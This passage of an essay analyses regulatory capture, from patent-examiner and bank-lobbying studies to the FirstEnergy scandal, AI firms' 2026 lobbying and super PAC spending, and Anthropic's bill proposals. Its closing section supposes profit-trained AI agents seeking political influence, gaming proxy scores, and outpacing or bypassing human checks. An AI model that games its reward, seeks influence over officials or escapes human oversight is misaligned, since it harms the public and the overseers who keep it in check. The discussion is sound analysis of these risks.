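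Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year without industry influence. If that influence reduces the benefit to $40 million, capture is weak, and abolishing the rule would leave the public worse off. If it turns the benefit into a loss of $10 million, capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Stigler and his followers mostly had in mind rules that protect existing firms from competition. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades is "corrosive" capture, in which firms get an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them, and deregulation would not fix that.

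The test will miss some real cases, as its inventors admit. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that they concede, in a footnote, that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The closest they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they consider the proof of the airlines' role elusive. When a regulator does not meet the definition, the reason is often incomplete evidence, so the regulator may still be captured.

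### Jobs for former officials

The most studied channel is the "revolving door", in which officials may go easy on a firm in the hope of getting a job there. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that future jobs can work better than bribes, without an explicit deal.

The best evidence comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on $160,000. Supervisors are too busy to check junior examiners' work closely. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners cannot choose easy applications from a firm they favour.

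Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. The lower figure adjusts for how generous each examiner was overall and how successful each firm's applications were overall.

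Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt the innocent explanation, which is that examiners approve a firm's applications and later want to join it because they admire its work. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal district, which might have hired them but didn't. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

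This largely meets the second part of the test. It does not meet the third, because nothing in the data shows that the law firms set out to obtain the leniency. They may hire former examiners purely for their knowledge, and examiners hoping for a job may be lenient without being asked. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply any agreement and that a social norm would produce the same results. Special treatment that stems from an examiner's wish for a job alone counts as capture under their definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's.

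In banking, by contrast, more regulators moved to banks when their agencies were issuing more severe penalties, such as orders to stop a practice. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found this in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, using about 35,000 online CVs of current and former regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have moved at those times. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators gain by "schooling", in which strict and complicated enforcement makes people who understand it more valuable to banks. The harm to the public might then be needless complexity rather than leniency. Something similar may happen among lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study in which law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission tended to hire its tougher prosecutors.

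Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent", and it is much the weaker of the two designs. It counts everyone who left an agency in a given state and year, so it could not detect an examiner who was tough on most banks and lenient with one. Demand for people who understand the rules also rises when enforcement is heavy, regardless of what individual regulators do to get a job. Both results could easily be true, because regulators as a group could gain from strict rules while some individuals bend them for a prospective employer. The patent office is also an unusually easy place to do favours, because one junior person makes the decision and the firm knows that person's name.

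Share prices do not settle whether a regulator has been captured. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that when financial firms hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015, their shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry. Investors evidently thought the recruits valuable, but they would have thought so whether the recruits brought favours or expertise. Which they bring probably varies by agency, as a survey of the research in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes.

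### Softer enforcement

A firm can also try to influence how an agency applies existing rules. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Thomas Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take formal action against US banks that lobbied than against those that did not.

Lambert found that the banks that lobbied took more risk and performed worse than the others, which counts against the explanation that well-run banks might both lobby more and get into less trouble. Regulators may still have treated the lobbying banks gently for some other reason, such as fear of upsetting a bank that matters to the local economy. Lambert used instruments to deal with this, but they carry the same uncertainty as the instruments in studies of lobbying's financial returns. Even so, the poor performance is hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbyists were merely telling regulators how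 sound their banks were.

### Hidden allies

An official who receives the same comment on a draft rule from a company and a charity may reasonably give it more weight than if only the company had sent it, because the charity seems to have no stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2021) examines whether that trust is justified, covering federal rule-making from 2003 to 2016. The same team studied corporate giving in *Tax Exempt Lobbying*.

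"Hall of Mirrors: Corporate Philanthropy and Strategic Advocacy" (Bertrand et al., 2021) found that shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than those of other non-profits did. When non-profits that had recently received money from the foundation commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

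Companies may give to charities that already agree with them, or a grant may pay for staff time to write comments the charity already wanted to write. The timing is evidence against the first explanation but only weak evidence against the second. How much policy changed is also uncertain, since an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it. The harm can occur without anyone lying, because an official who does not know about the grant will mistake two related opinions for independent ones and be more confident than the evidence warrants.

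### A shared outlook

Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. In his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, he argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis were inclined to adopt the views of people they identified with, looked up to or knew socially. A banker who shares an official's education and friends may be able to influence that official without offering anything.

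Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to demonstrate. An official who agrees with a bank may have absorbed its assumptions or may have examined its arguments and found them good, and might not know which. Carpenter and Moss accept cultural capture as a possible mechanism but hold it to the same standard as the others, so a change in intellectual fashion counts only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it. This standard excludes the purest form of Kwak's idea, in which nobody planned anything. Cultural capture deserves less weight for now because no study of it is comparable to the one on patents.

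### Electric utilities and the FirstEnergy scandal

Electric utilities are a natural place to apply the test, because many have a local monopoly and a state commission sets their prices. The commission typically lets a utility recover its reasonable expenses plus a return on the money invested in its network:

allowed revenue = expenses + (rate of return × capital invested)

If a utility has $10 billion invested, half of it shareholders' money, raising the shareholders' return by one percentage point earns them an extra $50 million a year before tax. Spread over 2 million customers, that is $25 each, the same small sum that the oil quotas Stigler described cost each American.

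The public interest is fairly easy to state in utility regulation. Customers should pay enough to attract the investment that reliable service needs, and no more. There is some evidence that regulators have moved away from this standard. Werner and Jarvis (2022), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, found that the returns commissions allow have fallen far less since the 1980s than the cost of raising capital has.

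The industry's role is harder to establish. Utilities try to influence the outcome by hiring experts to argue for higher returns in almost every case. But a commission might also keep returns high because it copies neighbouring commissions, dislikes sudden changes or worries about blackouts. It also relies on the utility for much of what it knows about costs, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. On this evidence, customers probably pay too much, and capture is one of several plausible reasons.

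FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility company, is an extreme case in which there is little doubt about the industry's role. In July 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which made electricity customers pay for a bailout of about $1.3 billion, mostly for two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted that it and the subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a non-profit group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, in return for his help with the law. Householder used the money to elect allies who made him speaker, and later to defeat a petition for a referendum on the law. A jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

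Supporters of the rescue argued that it served the public interest because nuclear plants produce power without carbon emissions. But the same law subsidised two old coal plants and weakened the state's targets for renewable energy and efficiency, so it is hard to believe that emissions were the main concern. Earlier rescue proposals had stalled, and this one passed within months of Householder becoming speaker. Together with the company's admission, this evidence meets all three parts of the test about as well as any case could.

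FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state's utility regulator, and said he then used his office to further FirstEnergy's interests. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges and died in 2024 before any trial. Ohio prosecutors also charged two former FirstEnergy executives that year, and both pleaded not guilty.

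*Regulatory Capture*, a law-journal article, classes bribes and promises of jobs as corruption and reserves "capture" for subtler forms of influence. That distinction can help regulators recognise early warning signs, but Carpenter and Moss's definition covers any means, legal or not. This broader definition suits a comparison with AI agents better, because the harm to the public does not depend on whether the influence was criminal.

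Dividing $1.3 billion by $60 million gives almost $22 per $1, but the rescue returned far less. A state court blocked the nuclear charge just before customers were due to start paying it, and the legislature repealed it in March 2021. The coal subsidies lasted until 2025. FirstEnergy also paid a $230 million federal penalty. If the FBI had not investigated, the scheme might have looked very profitable, and outsiders would have seen only a utility that lobbied for a law and got it. Proof of intent tends to come from seized messages and confessions, so the test is most reliable where someone has committed a crime. Legal capture is therefore probably much more common than proven cases suggest.

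### When industry input is expertise

Regulators need the firms they regulate, because the people who know most about how a reactor or a trading desk might fail usually work for a company that runs one. An agency that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* goes further and argues that some openness to capture can be worth accepting if it improves the rules. Carpenter and Moss's idea of weak capture is compatible with this, since a rule that favours the industry may still be much better than no rule.

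In Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), Lucca and colleagues warn that closing the revolving door by limiting where regulators can work next, with no other change to their incentives, may make it even harder to recruit and keep good ones. About 88% of the people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest.

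The test can separate expertise from capture when a decision's results can be measured. If examiners had favoured their future employers because they understood those firms' inventions better, the extra patents should have been at least as good as the rest, but they were worse. The lobbying banks fail the same test. It is also easier to tell expertise from capture if someone without a stake can check what the firm said, or if the firm volunteered facts that hurt its own case.

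The test is often inconclusive when there is no measurable result. Rules against rare disasters are the hardest to judge, because ten years without a disaster would be expected under a good rule and quite likely under a lax one too. Many claims of capture in AI policy concern rules of this kind.

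## AI companies' political spending as a test case

Most studies of corporate influence concern industries that had been lobbying for decades when the data begin. AI developers are newcomers, so researchers can observe their political operations almost from the start. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $80,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2024 and $1.9 million a year later, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

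### Lobbying since 2023

The growth began in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled that year, and industry hired 85% of them, according to a count cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The company figures for 2025 come from Transformer, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Those for Meta's third quarter come from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The combined row comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of the filings by the watchdog POGO.

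| Company | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.01 | 1.97 | in combined row |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.20 | in combined row |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | in combined row |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined (POGO) | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.5 |

POGO's totals are higher than the sum of the three companies' figures, perhaps because POGO also counts fees that outside lobbying firms report. The two counts are not interchangeable, but both show rapid growth. By POGO's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

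Google and Microsoft belong to an older group of companies that spend large, steady sums on lobbying. The seven biggest US technology companies spent $21.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as in the first. About $14 million of that came from Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Tesla, and the rest came from Meta and Nvidia. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that Alphabet alone hired 88 lobbyists in the first quarter. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together hired 307, more than one for every two members of Congress.

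Lobbying filings name the topics a company lobbied on but rarely the position it took. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement in the second quarter, and AI labs had added antitrust by the third quarter. Most of these are ordinary concerns for a firm that sells software, seeks government contracts and wants to avoid lawsuits. Issue One, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, says the larger platforms were trying to weaken safeguards after losing court cases over harm to children.

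AI companies' political spending is tiny compared with the stakes, as in Tullock's puzzle. In September 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8 million a year on lobbying, less than 0.001% of that value.

### Two camps and the crypto model

The large sums went to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. This total combines money from two camps that were fighting each other, though the Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, presents it as one industry's effort to buy influence.

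Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The network's backers also wanted to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules.

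Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave the network's non-profit arm $20 million early in 2026. Anthropic had given $40 million in total by the election, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). It restricted its contribution to policy education, but other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave directly to the network's PACs.

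The model came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit in 2024 for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed that 91% of its candidates had won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that a group can produce such a number by giving fairly small sums to many candidates who are going to win anyway, which also rewards friends and makes the group look unbeatable. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races, where chance alone would give about 9. This is the selection problem discussed earlier, except that here the spender creates it on purpose by backing likely winners.

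The appearance of success can still be valuable. If legislators believe a super PAC can end their careers, some will drop a bill before the group has spent anything against them. White argues that much of crypto's leverage in Congress came from this fear. An election spender's return therefore depends partly on its reputation, which a visible defeat would damage.

### What the election money bought

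The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little in policy unless its attack frightened legislators elsewhere.

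Leading the Future was cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The network's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, and Gage counts two more defeats for the network in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

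Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) judged that the industry's groups had failed while pro-safety groups "won big". Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) reported that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

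The safety groups' victories are not good evidence that their money worked, however, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and Public First's record divides along party lines. All four Democrats whom Gage lists among its candidates won, while four of the five Republicans lost. If the network's money had decided these races, its Republicans should have done better. Two other groups hostile to the AI industry targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but most of those were Republicans too. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

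The two sides' budgets cannot explain the result either. By Gage's figures, pro-safety and populist groups reported spending $44.4 million, against $27.9 million for the industry side. But Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, so a lack of money did not hold it back.

None of this shows the benefit per dollar, because the donors want legislation that Congress has not yet passed. Suppose a national law overriding state rules would be worth $10 billion to Leading the Future's donors. The initial $100 million would pay for itself if it raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, a change too small to detect from which candidates won and lost.

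The return could also be negative, which Kang's model of energy lobbying rules out by assumption. Bores said the spending against him served to "elevate the issue of AI". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside such local contests, but expects members of Congress to fear the industry's PACs less, and predicts that a strong safety bill will pass early in 2027. If the spending lowered the hypothetical law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the donors lost $100 million in expected value on top of the $100 million they spent.

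The industry's record outside elections is mixed. In mid-2025 a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules collapsed less than a day after two senators agreed on a compromise, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy, but the administration already disliked regulation and might have done much the same without the gifts.

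The campaign is good evidence that AI companies and their investors seek influence, but not that they profit from it. One election shows at most that conspicuous spending for an unpopular industry can fail, and quiet lobbying over a definition in a bill may be more effective.

### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Legal scholars have good reasons to expect regulatory capture in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, scarce outside expertise and concentrated resources make it especially prone to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that companies could capture a central AI regulator, but adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Both warnings are predictions, so neither can satisfy Carpenter and Moss's three-part test.

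That test begins by defining the public interest, which is hard to agree on for AI. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts about what AI regulation should achieve and recorded 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about fairness could disagree about whether the same law had moved away from the public interest.

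Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy. They mainly feared that companies' influence would leave the rules too weak or prevent any rules at all. That is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to Stigler's account of firms using regulation to keep out rivals. The use of rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought it was not yet a goal because AI developers had not managed to commercialise their products, though they have since done so.

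The experts also thought that ideas mattered more than money. In fifteen interviews, they identified agenda-setting as an important channel, for example telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in thirteen interviews, the industry's influence over academic research in ten, the selective release of information in nine, and donations and gifts in only four. The interviews predate the $180 million, so the ranking might be different today. Still, it suggests that lobbying budgets reflect only part of the industry's influence, since a company can shape what officials see as the problem without paying a lobbyist to discuss a bill.

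The study has several limits. Wei and colleagues chose experts partly by convenience and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it affects policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, playing down risks and disregarding existing laws. Two team members read each of 100 news articles, and the team counted 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

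The count cannot support that conclusion. The researchers drew 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, mostly from periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the count depends heavily on which articles were chosen. The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which made the dataset cleaner but does not show that another team would get the same results.

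A bigger problem is that the list of mechanisms includes conduct that need not involve regulatory capture. Disregarding existing laws, including copyright and privacy law, was among the most frequent mechanisms, but a company can break a law without capturing the body that enforces it. The list also includes "playing victim" and "hyping technologies", and a firm could do both without changing any rules. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and their list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look for it.

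One of their examples comes closer to meeting the test. The EU's AI Act names safety and fundamental rights among its aims, so there is a stated public interest. Companies helped draft a code of practice under the Act, and successive drafts shifted in the industry's direction, weakening the protections for human rights until they became optional. To show that companies caused this shift, a study would need to compare their comments with the changes from draft to draft, and rule out the Commission's own wish to make Europe more competitive as the cause.

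No one has proven that AI companies have captured AI policy as a whole, but this offers little reassurance because many of the rules are new or still under debate.

### Anthropic's proposals and their critics

In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

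A month earlier, safety advocates had made nearly the opposite complaint after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), they considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

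Sacks's suspicion fits Stigler's theory that established firms welcome rules that hinder newcomers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue can easily absorb it, but a start-up with $50 million may not survive. In October Sacks objected that the leaked bill covered any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more firms as computing gets cheaper.

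Anthropic's commercial position adds to the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An industry-wide slowdown might preserve its lead. But Karpf's conclusion differs from Sacks's because Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

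There are also reasons to doubt that the proposals are meant to protect Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival developers, responded favourably to the September essay, which would be odd if its proposals mainly helped Anthropic against them. The proposals could still help all the large developers against smaller ones, but a waiting period tied to much stronger models would delay the leading developer first. The bill's safety-minded critics also thought it gave the government too little power, and a weak rule would do little to keep new competitors out.

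The safety advocates worry that a company that writes the first draft can set the limits of the debate. They can accept that Anthropic's concern is sincere and still object that its bill would displace stronger ones. In Anthropic's defence, a bill with a high bar for blocking models may be easier to pass and harder for an overzealous official to abuse. Whether those advantages are worth the loss of protection depends on the stronger bill's chances of passing, which the November election probably changed.

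Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the proposals with different alternatives. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to hold developers accountable through product liability, without an approval regime. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Compared with product liability alone, almost any licensing or testing rule looks excessive, and a large company's support for it looks self-interested. Safety advocates compare the same rule with a stricter bill, so the company's support looks to them like an attempt to weaken that bill.

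Neither case yet meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress has enacted neither proposal. Anthropic intends to influence the law, as does everyone else in the dispute. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those made by companies that stand to gain. An investor who profits from lightly regulated start-ups has as much reason to denounce a safety rule as an established developer has to propose one.

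### Whether a public mission changes how a firm lobbies

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Some writers on AI policy argue that competition makes such missions irrelevant. Training a leading model takes so much money that only investors and large technology companies can supply it, and they expect a return. A developer that gave up profit for safety would lose its funding, computing power and staff to one that did not. The developers still at the frontier, they conclude, must therefore behave like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe, and their policy teams will end up doing ordinary corporate lobbying.

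Their main example is the attempt by OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire Altman and the staff, and within days he was back in charge. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* observes that AI companies spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation" and argues that this did not last. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

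The argument predicts that companies in the same business will lobby in much the same way, but in 2026 Anthropic paid for a campaign for stronger safeguards while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for one against them. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the midterm spending as a reflection of the industry's competing visions of the future. The comparison is imperfect because Brockman's gifts were personal and OpenAI's own lobbying may differ from his politics. Even so, the split is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition has already forced every developer into the same position.

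A defender of the argument can reply that safety rules are profitable for Anthropic. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a company may back regulation to gain a political advantage over rivals whose behaviour is unpopular, or to make competitors bear the costs of practices it has already adopted. Either could be true of Anthropic. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as profit-seeking, the theory no longer predicts how a profit-seeking company will lobby.

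Donations of this size are also unlikely to hurt a company competitively. Forty million dollars is 0.004% of a $1 trillion company, and no investor would withdraw over it. Anthropic could have given the money out of pure conviction and remained at the frontier. The selection argument is stronger when pursuing a mission would put a company at a real disadvantage, for example if a law would delay its best product by three months while a foreign rival carried on. The leaked bill is the nearest thing to evidence about such cases. A profit-maximiser would be expected to ask for the bill's high bar for blocking a model, but so might a company that wanted some law to pass and doubted that Congress would accept a stricter one.

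## Comparing a corporation with an AI agent trained on profit

In 2026 Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing political campaigns, so competition evidently leaves the people who run a firm some freedom to choose their goals. Training might leave an AI agent much less freedom. The corporate record is a good precedent only if such differences do not matter much. People were debating how closely corporations resemble AI well before anyone could train an agent to run a business.

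### Who drew the comparison, and why

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that corporations are artificial agents that people already live alongside. A corporation has goals, makes plans and owns property, and competition eliminates those that fail to protect their wealth. It can outlive all its members and act against even the most powerful of them, as Apple did when it fired Steve Jobs in 1985. It cannot vote, so it tries to influence people who can. Kuipers also thought that a corporation has no conscience, because it cannot feel shame or guilt. If it cares only about avoiding punishment, it may lobby to change the law or treat fines as a cost of doing business. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and he wanted to make corporations better members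 of society.

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Boing Boing (2017), reporting on the talk, noted that another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, held a similar view. Stross argued that every company, whatever it sells, has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Companies usually earn revenue through their ordinary business, but sometimes they try to change their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless. Car makers, for example, need laws and towns that favour cars over trams, so they pay for lobbyists and, when they can get away with it, bribes. This is very close to the argument about AI agents rewarded on profit, although Stross saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon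 and used the idea to explain the present.

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applied the comparison to AI governance. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the corporation, but their stock options give them "the same reward function as the machine". His example of the result is Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin.

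Casper's *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* applied the comparison to AI developers. They compete for money and computing power, lobby for political influence and conceal information that might expose them to lawsuits. Casper wanted AI safety researchers to be more critical of these companies, which employ many of them. A Google DeepMind employee objected that many of the criticisms apply equally well to individual safety researchers. That is true, but individuals have far less money and power, so it matters less if their incentives are slightly wrong.

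*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, firms and states could drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions. Lobbying is one way the drift could spread, because it turns economic power into political power.

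These writers all use lobbying as an illustration, and none of them measures it. They give reasons to expect profit-seekers of any kind to behave alike, which is weaker than evidence that they do.

### The case against the comparison

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the fullest list of objections. Corporations are very good at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, but much worse at work that one person has to do alone. In 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than its strongest player. The entry argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so a company is usually a worse strategist than its smartest employee. Because a company's thinking happens in human heads, it has no basic speed advantage over a person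 and can do little to improve its own intelligence.

Corporations also pursue profit inconsistently. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution or because they care about other things. A company's behavior sometimes looks more like an effort to survive, or the result of lazy management, than the pursuit of profit. Even the people at a tobacco company would balk at a plan that would also kill them.

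Rivals of its own size, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public also restrain a corporation, and all are made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Much of the pressure to obey the law falls on managers personally. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who risked prison for it would not receive all of the benefit.

A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits. In Arbital's account, it could rewrite its own algorithms, think far faster than people, and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Eventually it might be so far ahead that it no longer had to bargain with anyone.

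Most of these differences would make the AI more dangerous than a corporation, so they should not reassure anyone who finds the corporate precedent alarming. They also apply only to a machine far more capable than any human. An agent that runs a mail-order business still has competitors, needs its customers and cannot ignore a court. But it may well differ from a firm in its consistency, speed, ability to be copied and lack of human staff. Some of these traits make it more likely to seek influence, and others less likely.

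### How strongly profit shapes behaviour

Kuipers and Stross both rely on market selection, which is slow. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500 share index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now, mostly because companies buy one another. Even 20 years is long enough for an unprofitable habit to survive. Kuipers also concludes from US court decisions that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. Stock options tie managers more closely to profit, but some managers apparently still spend company money on their own politics.

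Training acts directly on whatever makes the decisions, after every batch of runs. It would tend to discourage an agent from spending money on a senator without a return, and to reinforce any profitable way of influencing officials. Training therefore makes influence-seeking more likely than market selection does where it visibly raises profit, and less likely where it does not.

Training on profit may also produce an agent that wants something besides profit. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter (2026) models AI agents that value both their firm's profit and a "proxy score", such as a test result they can get without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. Agents that chase the score leave less computing capacity for useful work. Firms then want fewer employees and wages fall, which makes useful work more profitable at the margin,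 so the agents shift back toward it. This effect is weaker if chasing the score also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys profits but not scores.

This kind of market discipline restrains only agents that neglect profit. Lobbying on a firm's behalf is profitable, so the mechanism in Pinter's model would not stop an agent from doing it.

### People who can refuse

A firm that wants to bribe a legislator needs accountants, lawyers and go-betweens, and any of them might expose the bribe. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about states, whose soldiers and police can refuse an order. They expect AI to weaken this check in business as well, because a harmful industry could easily hire competent AI workers.

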